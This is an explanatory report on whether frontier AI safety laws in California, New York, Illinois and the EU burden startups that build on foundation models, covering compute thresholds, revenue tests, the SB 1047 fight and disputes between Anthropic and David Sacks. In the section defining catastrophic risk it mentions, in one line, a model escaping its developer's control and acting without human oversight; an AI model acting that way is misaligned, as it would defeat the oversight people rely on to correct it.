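# Does regulation of frontier AI models spread to the startups that build on them?

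## How startups use foundation models and what the frontier laws require

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the few companies that train the largest AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have one, and none targets startups that sell products such as tutoring apps or tools for lawyers. The dispute is over whether the laws affect these startups anyway. A startup that retrains another company's model might itself count as a regulated developer. Even if it doesn't, the law might raise the price or limit the availability of the models it depends on.

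In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators declared a need to track the most advanced AI systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (reprinted in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Whether they spared smaller companies that burden depends on where startups sit in the AI supply chain, which companies the laws apply to, and what they require.

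### The supply chain

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Startups work at every level of the chain that produces and sells foundation models.

Suppliers of chips and computing are at the top of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and the startup Lambda rent them out through their clouds. Companies that train foundation models buy this capacity in bulk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the largest of these companies, and Mistral AI, a startup founded in Paris in 2023, also trains foundation models.

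Companies further down modify a model somebody else trained, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data with far less computing than the original training took. Nous Research, for instance, built its Hermes models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. It could do so because Llama is open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them. Other companies send requests to a model that its developer hosts, through a paid interface called an API, and build a product around the answers without ever handling the parameters. Jasper, whose software drafts marketing copy, started out this way on OpenAI's GPT-3. The customers for these products come last, and they can be startups too, such as a young architecture practice that pays for a drafting tool.

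Real chains are often longer. Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, a briefing from an American advocacy group for startups, describes an architect who makes floor plans with one startup's tool. That startup fine-tunes a construction-industry model from a second startup, which uses a third to store and label its training data. According to Engine, most startups license a foundation model from a market leader or use an open one, then fine-tune it and build on it. Companies that modify models and companies that only call them are both downstream developers.

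How a startup gets its model affects how much it depends on its supplier. A startup that uses an API depends on its supplier every day, because the supplier can raise the price, change the terms or retire the model. A startup that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running its copy whatever the developer does, though it still needs that developer or a rival to publish the next one.

### Measuring training compute

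All four laws pick out their models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Nobody needs to count the operations one by one, because a simple estimate comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter, given the error in that prediction, takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, the estimate counts only those parameters.

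Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The three American states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about sixteen times the compute used to train this model. The model also falls below the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, 10^25 FLOP, though by much less. To reach 10^26 FLOP on the same data, a developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion active parameters. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens adds 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

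The measure leaves out the computing that a model uses to answer questions. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that newer reasoning models incur much of their cost at that stage. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### The rules in December 2026

The laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same template. They apply to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. They put heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as a large developer.

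California's SB 53 came first and took effect on January 1, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both the amended New York law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeat California's definitions almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere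 else (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The state duties centre on catastrophic risk. Legislators defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

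The EU's AI Act uses a related concept, systemic risk. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, presumes that a model carries this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Duties | Penalties | Start | Source |
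|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, every frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation against whistleblowers | No civil penalty in the act's penalty clause; employees can sue over retaliation | January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
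| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | All of the above, plus a published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use; an anonymous channel for employees | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Close to California's at both levels, without the whistleblower rules; incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership statement every two years and share the regulator's costs | Large developers only: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
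| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Close to California's at both levels; incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also need a yearly independent audit, file a yearly ownership statement and pay a fee | As in New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and misuse | Fines; Article 101 of the Act caps them at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models by August 2, 2027 | European Commission |

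A startup that managed to train a model above 10^26 FLOP with less than $500 million in revenue would face California's lighter duties, which are modest. Its transparency report needs seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and the types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The company can include these in the model card that developers already commonly publish with a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the whole bill "very light-touch" because it lets companies choose their own safety standards and only requires them to explain what they do.

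Large developers have more obligations. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can also be penalized for violating its own published framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. California's lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the threshold, but Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement for large developers.

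New York and Illinois require only large frontier developers to file ownership statements, but the daily fine applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing. Neither legislature defined "large frontier model". Read on its own, the fine provision could cover a startup that hosts a big open-weight model on its own servers. The more natural reading is that only those required to file can be fined for not filing, though a startup's lawyer would likely still flag the wording.

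The EU's law differs from the states' in a way that matters more to small companies, because it has no revenue test and places duties on developers of every general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a foundation model), not only those with systemic risk. The Commission's working criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It describes that amount of compute as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, which by the formula above means about 17 trillion tokens. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

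A startup that trained the 70-billion-parameter model above would have no duties as a frontier developer under California, New York or Illinois law. If it trained the model for the European market, it would already have the EU's basic duties, because the model's compute is 63 times the Commission's criterion.

Enforcement in Europe has only recently begun. Just before the Commission's powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, which implies that some recipients had no models in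 that category. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has followed up with two of the biggest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for details of recent safety incidents.

### Laws on models and laws on uses

Much of what startups say about AI regulation concerns laws that regulate uses of AI systems, such as ranking job applicants or handling personal data, while frontier laws regulate the making of a model. The laws on use apply to the company that uses the system, whatever the size of its model. The Center for Data Innovation puts Colorado's statute on automated decisions, California's rules on the same subject and the amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act in this group.

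Enployable, a Virginia startup that Engine profiles, runs a platform that matches job candidates with employers. Hiring is one of the "consequential decisions" that Colorado and California regulate, so a product like this has to take those rules into account even if it runs on a small model of the company's own. But the company would not become a frontier developer by calling the most powerful model on the market through an API, because it would not have trained that model.

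Europe's AI Act contains both rules on AI models and rules on particular uses of AI, so the two are easy to confuse. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software for sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. Some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, starting on December 2, 2027, according to Uuk. A founder who complains about the AI Act may mean the rules on uses, the rules on models, or both.

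Engine cites estimates of tens of thousands of dollars in initial spending, followed by further costs, for the notices, reports and impact assessments required by rules on consequential decisions. These estimates are not evidence of what SB 53 costs. Engine's count of more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025 likewise covers AI bills of every kind.

### Direct coverage and indirect effects

A frontier law can affect a startup through direct coverage or indirect effects. Direct coverage means the startup meets the law's definition of a regulated developer. An indirect effect is a cost or loss to a startup the law doesn't cover, caused by how covered companies, investors or officials respond to the law.

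Direct coverage can come about in three ways:

- The startup trains a foundation model of its own above the threshold.
- It modifies another company's model heavily enough to count as a developer; the states include fine-tuning in the compute total, and the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute.
- It stays as it is, and lawmakers move the threshold down to meet it.

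The indirect channels run through other people's decisions:

- Prices: a covered developer spends money on compliance and recovers part of it from its API customers.
- Access: a developer delays a release, restricts who may use a model, or decides against publishing the parameters.
- Contracts: a developer protects itself by writing usage limits, monitoring or reporting duties into its customers' terms.
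- Investment: investors pay less for a startup because they expect the law to cover it one day.
- Imitation: officials begin to expect the same paperwork from companies that the law leaves alone.

Some of the rules help startups. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell downstream companies what a model can and cannot do, how to integrate it and what kinds of data went into it. A startup with one engineer and no bargaining power would struggle to get this information by asking for it. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream companies, as Mätzler notes.

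Engine is mostly concerned about the indirect channels. It expects some of the new duties to raise the cost of developing models, which developers could pass on to startups. It thinks mandatory audits and badly drafted liability rules are the most likely to affect the price and supply of models. Neither could have done so yet under the three state laws, because none of them makes developers liable for whatever their users do with a model, and only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028.

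## The case that frontier rules will burden startups

Engine worries mainly about the price and supply of models. Venture capitalists argue more broadly, and more angrily, that rules aimed at the largest AI developers will end up protecting those developers, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The best-known advocate of this view is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. In July 2024 its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda*, in which they described bad government policy as the main threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups, in contrast to Big Tech.

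The people who make this case have interests that don't always match those of small companies. a16z profits when startups grow, but it has also invested in OpenAI. David Sacks, the argument's most prominent advocate in Washington, co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. He was the White House's "AI czar" in 2025 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Engine advocates for startups and has received funding from Google.

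### Five premises

Anjney Midha (2024) sets out most of the argument in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview published by a16z. He was then a general partner at the firm and sat on the board of Mistral, whose open-weight models he praises in the interview. He argues against SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. The full argument has five premises, any of which could fail while the others hold.

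Midha expects a fixed threshold to cover more companies over time. He argues that algorithms are improving and computing is getting cheaper, so models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP will soon match today's largest, and the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". But better algorithms help keep models below the threshold, because a model that needs less compute stays under it however capable the model is. Cheaper computing could bring startups above the threshold, because a training run that only a giant can afford today may fit a startup's budget in a few years. His interviewer adds that the bill would have treated an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s as a national security threat, but the interviewer is confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. At roughly a billion operations per second, a G4 would need about three billion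 years to reach 10^26.

He also objects to the $100 million test because he thinks the bill left it unclear whether training costs include researchers' salaries, data, earlier runs or the cost of a base model that somebody else trained. A startup near the threshold would need lawyers to find out whether it met the test.

In this account, compliance costs are largely fixed. Somebody has to read the statute and write the safety framework whether the company has 20 employees or 20,000. If the work costs $1 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $5 million would spend 20%. Midha calls the bill a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation". But a small company bears these costs only if the law covers it, so the argument is weak unless the thresholds widen to include small companies.

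Engine argues that frontier rules could burden even startups that will never train a large model, because covered developers may pass on their costs or supply fewer models. Midha doesn't discuss API prices. His argument is about startups that train or modify models.

Midha's strongest point concerns liability for open-weight models. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't see what people do with their copies and can't recall them. If the law holds the developer liable for harm done with a copy that a stranger has retrained, its safest course is to publish nothing. Midha compares this to holding a car maker liable for every accident in a car that its driver has modified. Startups that build on free models would lose their supply, even if no law covered the startups themselves and no threshold ever moved. But the argument depends on a law that imposes such liability, and the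 three state laws now in force or about to take effect do not.

The last premise is that large developers gain from the rules. Midha says that companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" will shape the definitions to suit themselves, and he calls the bill "blatant regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Here the advantage would come from costs that large developers can bear and their rivals can't. That advantage disappears if the law exempts the rivals, because then only the large developers pay.

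### The campaign against SB 1047

Most of these premises took their present form in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and the state Senate passed on May 21 of that year. As Midha describes it, the bill would have required developers to certify before training that a model would not provide "hazardous capabilities", and to build in safeguards. Fees and fines on developers would have funded a new state agency to oversee them. A developer that misrepresented a model's capabilities to the agency would have risked prosecution for perjury.

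The campaign's most memorable claim was based on this perjury clause. Early in the interview, a16z correctly says that a developer could go to jail for lying to the agency. Later, Midha says that no rational founder or academic would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to push the technology forward. He seems to place the danger in building AI, but under the bill it came from making a false statement to the state. A founder whose model had cost less than $100 million to train would not have had to certify anything.

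Wiener replied in an open letter to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator that the talk of jail was false, since perjury requires a knowing lie. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. Midha's claim that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly cause harm was also too strong, as the bill required "reasonable assurance". His complaint about modified models had more substance, because the bill left the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned cheaply.

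In August 2024 lawmakers removed the criminal penalties and the new agency from the bill and softened its standard to "reasonable care". Opposition continued, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that Newsom's veto echoed tech leaders' warnings that the bill would stifle the AI boom. "Thank god, AI is still legal," one guest told the reporter at a "Veto Party" in a San Francisco hacker house.

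The startups' side won the veto of SB 1047, but Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that such a law could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data. His veto message did mention the risk to innovation, but a bill written to meet these other objections would place duties on more small companies than SB 1047 would have.

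Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out liability for what users do with a model, which had been the basis for the most alarming claims. TechCrunch found Silicon Valley much less hostile this time. The remaining critics objected to the paperwork. According to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a tech industry trade group, warned of "a compliance minefield without clear standards". That argument may have merit for Google or Meta, but it is weak for startups, because SB 53's paperwork falls almost entirely on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

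### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. Two weeks later, Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

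According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules, with thresholds that protect startups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem", comparing such rules to the labels on food and medicine.

There is reason for suspicion, because Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and other AI companies already did, as Semafor notes. Such a law adds little work for a company that already complies, while making its rivals do the same. But the rivals SB 53 burdens are other large developers. A startup below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the law, so in October 2025 Sacks could at most say that Anthropic was encouraging other states to pass worse laws.

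Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge again in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker had also made it. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He added that whether regulation entrenches large companies depends on its content.

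Sacks had a stronger case against Anthropic's next proposal. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal safety bill. Under the draft, independent evaluators would test laboratories and their models, and the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The next day Sacks published a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

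The draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches it at about 111 billion active parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024 would cross it with 60% more compute. Most startups train nothing close to this size, and Sacks concedes as much by writing "eventually" in his post. Still, the draft's lower threshold is the best evidence so far for the fear that thresholds will move toward smaller companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it listed the compute threshold among the areas where lawmakers should build on the bill. A year later it was circulating a draft with a lower threshold. How much this would burden small developers depends on whether Congress pairs it with a revenue test, as the states do for their heavier duties.

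Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, 2026, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. He put current leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said smaller firms and independent developers would bear the cost of rules meant for much stronger systems, while the companies with the most money would absorb it most easily. EconoTimes connects this to his earlier argument that small, focused models pressure the leading companies because they are cheaper and faster. If he is right about that, a low threshold would burden the competitors that keep API prices down.

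Other critics accused Anthropic of self-interest for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to revise the draft. Both sides may be right about Anthropic's motives, but the effect on startups depends on where the threshold sits and what companies above it must do.

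Sacks supports some rules for frontier developers. In September 2026 he said that the United States should set some transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Midha, by contrast, wants "zero liability at the model layer". Product liability has no compute threshold, so a startup that sells a faulty product can face a lawsuit just as OpenAI can.

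### What the startups themselves complain about

Founders often describe their troubles in the same terms as the investors but name different causes. At a roundtable Axios held in New York on June 3, 2026, participants warned that new AI rules could entrench big tech. The American Innovators Network, which a16z and Y Combinator helped launch, sponsored the event and says it wants to give "little tech" a voice. Of the five takeaways Axios published, two are about regulation and three are about hiring, stock market listings and job losses. None of the founders quoted mentions a compute threshold.

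The table sorts these complaints, and those of Midha and Sacks, by cause. It includes Sacks's July 2026 warning about Chinese open-weight models, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said that the American startups Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and that treating such models as stolen property would scare companies away from open models altogether.

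| Complaint | Who made it | Cause | Would a higher compute threshold help? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company can't comply with every privacy law that applies to it | Josh Schwartz, Phaselaw | Differing state privacy laws | No | Axios |
| Fifty states' standards are confusing and dangerous | John Dearie, Center for American Entrepreneurship | State laws of many kinds | Hardly | Axios |
| Startups should get new models before the public does | Mehdi Jamei, Veris AI | Decisions about who gets early access | Only if a frontier law causes the delay | Axios |
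| Some use regulation to raise the barrier to entry | Dmitri Mirakyan, Creed | No particular law named | Unclear | Axios |
| Calling Chinese open-weight models stolen would deter companies from using them | David Sacks | Intellectual property disputes | No | ChinaTechNews.com |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse of their models | Anjney Midha | Liability in SB 1047 | Only for startups that train their own models | Midha |
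| A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover smaller developers | David Sacks | The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | EconoTimes |

Jamei's complaint is the hardest to attribute to frontier rules. A frontier law could slow a model's release or restrict it to a few large customers, but a government can do the same without a law, and startups that lose access that way have no published rule to plan around. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that Washington has already blocked one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, on an ad hoc basis. According to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, some AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation were by June 2026 calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

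Midha's preferred remedy would not help most of these founders either. He wants lawmakers to regulate "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users" and leave models alone. Rules on malicious users would not threaten honest startups, but a hiring startup like Enployable already has to take rules on high-risk applications into account.

A federal frontier law also might not remove the patchwork of state laws that Schwartz and Dearie complain about. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that any override of state AI safety laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He thinks common federal standards make sense for matters such as public disclosure of testing and incident reporting, on which California, New York and Illinois already have nearly identical rules. With an override that narrow, Schwartz would still have to comply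 with every state's privacy law.

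## The case that high thresholds protect startups

Supporters of frontier laws think most founders can ignore them, because the laws apply only to companies that spend huge sums on training. The legislators behind the state laws take this view, as do the backers of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

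Anthropic argues the same, and it has commercial interests of its own. The laws regulate it, and Fortune reported that its revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, also counts tens of thousands of startups as customers and says that damaging them "makes no sense for us". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and often criticizes Anthropic harshly, reaches a similar conclusion about startups.

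### Who stays outside

The simplest version of the argument comes from the fight over SB 1047. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which covers the bill as amended in August 2024, explains that a company had almost no duties unless it spent $100 million on computing to train a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning a model of that size, or rented out a very large computing cluster. No agency could lower the two dollar thresholds, so only a new law could have extended the bill to cheaper models. Mowshowitz reports an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident of this, and he thinks the misunderstanding caused much of the alarm among founders.

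The dollar thresholds also bear on Midha's worry about fixed costs, because any company above them can, by definition, pay for a $100 million training run. Mowshowitz cites a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit under the bill would cost less than $500,000, or 0.5% of the cost of such a run. Few people had traded in the market, and audits were only one of the costs. But even an audit that cost ten times as much would be 5% of the cost of the run.

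Amodei similarly says that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue. This is slightly overstated, since a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP still has the lighter duties. A federal draft from June 2026 would come nearer to the exemption he describes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft follows the state laws closely but adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer.

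### Anthropic's scope test

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for how governments should handle the most serious risks from AI. The framework would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

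The table shows how this test and the one in the three state laws apply to invented companies. The compute figures again use the estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Invented company | Training compute | AI revenue | AI research and development | Covered by Anthropic's test? | Covered by the state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application startup that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 2 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 6.3 × 10^24 including the original training | $12 million | $8 million | No | No |
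| Young laboratory that trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $700 million | No | No |
| The same laboratory a year later | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $90 million | $1.1 billion | Yes | No |
| Frontier developer that trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | $8 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes, with the heavier duties |

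The application startup is far below all of the limits. It could grow to $2 billion in revenue and stay outside the test, as long as it never developed a model above 10^25 FLOP. Most companies that call themselves AI startups resemble this one, so the supporters' claim holds for them.

The young laboratory is the difficult case. Investors would call it a startup, and in its second year it has less than a fifth of the revenue that the test requires, but its spending still brings it under the test. Anthropic's test has no lighter tier, so the laboratory would take on every duty at once: a published safety framework, a risk report every six months, yearly certification, an independent evaluator, and a security program with regular penetration testing. If this cost $20 million a year, it would add about 2% to the laboratory's research spending. That increase is hardly ruinous, but state law would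 impose no duties on the same company until it trained a model more than four times as large.

Anthropic also does not say what counts as research and development. Suppose a laboratory spends $800 million on computing and $300 million on researchers. If some of the computing serves paying customers, its accountants and the regulator could disagree about whether its research and development spending has passed $1 billion. Midha made the same complaint about SB 1047's $100 million test. The ambiguity matters here only to companies with about a billion dollars to spend, which can afford lawyers to deal with it.

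The second condition is also relevant to Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft bill, regardless of whether 10^25 FLOP is a good threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill's scope includes the revenue and spending test, it would not cover "most of Silicon Valley". But the framework is an imperfect guide to the bill, because it suggests exploring licences for evaluators, whereas the draft lets them certify themselves, according to Hashim.

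One of the framework's duties would apply even to companies outside the test. Anyone with early or privileged access to a covered model that could be misused would have to protect it with security to match. This would include a startup that tried out an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Founders who want new models before the public gets them, as Jamei does, might have to pay for that security.

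### Duties placed upstream

High thresholds also place the safety work on the company that trains a model. Supporters want that company to test the model once for dangerous capabilities, so that the thousands of companies building on it don't each have to.

Some invented numbers show the possible saving. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year testing whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, and 10,000 startups use those models. Even if the developer passed on the whole cost in equal shares, each startup would pay $1,000. If each startup had to run its own test for $20,000, they would spend $200 million in total, and most would get the same answer.

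Many startups couldn't do the work that frontier regulation requires, however much they spent. A company that uses a model through an API can't examine the model's parameters or protect them from theft. It sees only its own users' requests, so it would miss an attacker who spread a project over several products. A developer that hosts its own model can examine and protect the parameters, and can look for such attackers across the products that use the model.

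SB 1047 also applied this principle to modified models. In an early explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters promised that companies adapting somebody else's model would have no new duties. Under the amended bill, a company that fine-tuned a model became responsible for it once it spent $10 million on the fine-tuning. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible. Midha saw this rule as a serious threat to open-weight models because it spared small companies by making the original developer answer for their modifications.

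Upstream duties save an application startup money compared with a law that regulates applications, but not compared with having no law at all. No American frontier law requires the startup to test for biological weapons, and it would not have to test without a law either. Midha prefers a law that regulates applications, which would give more of the work to companies like the application startup in the table.

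Testing by a model's developer also doesn't remove the risks of a startup's own product. The developer can establish that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, but it can't tell whether a tutoring app gives twelve-year-olds wrong answers in chemistry. Anthropic's terms already require companies that use its API to serve minors to verify ages, moderate content and comply with children's privacy laws, according to its *Policy* page. A high compute threshold doesn't reduce these duties, because they come from the supplier's terms and from laws on use.

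### What startups can learn about a model

Supporters also say that disclosure helps AI companies' customers. In its response to a draft report by California's AI working group, Anthropic called transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to build consumer trust. A startup could compare two suppliers' published test results before choosing one, and show the chosen supplier's results to a hospital or bank that asks which model its product uses.

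The American laws only partly serve this purpose. The documents they require mostly concern catastrophic risk, but a bank is more likely to ask about errors, confidentiality and service failures. The basic transparency report is more practical, though a startup could usually find its contents in the developer's ordinary documentation.

The EU's AI Act gives downstream companies more. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

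- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy;
- the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and prepared it.

The Act treats CV-sorting software as high-risk, so a startup that sells it in Europe has to write technical documentation for the product, including the parts it bought from others. Article 53 entitles the startup to facts about the model's data and limits that it could otherwise get only through the developer's goodwill. The startup can ask for these facts before signing a contract, copy the relevant ones into its own file, and spend its testing budget on what the developer couldn't have checked, such as whether the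 software ranks equally qualified applicants differently. If the developer refuses, the startup can complain to the AI Office.

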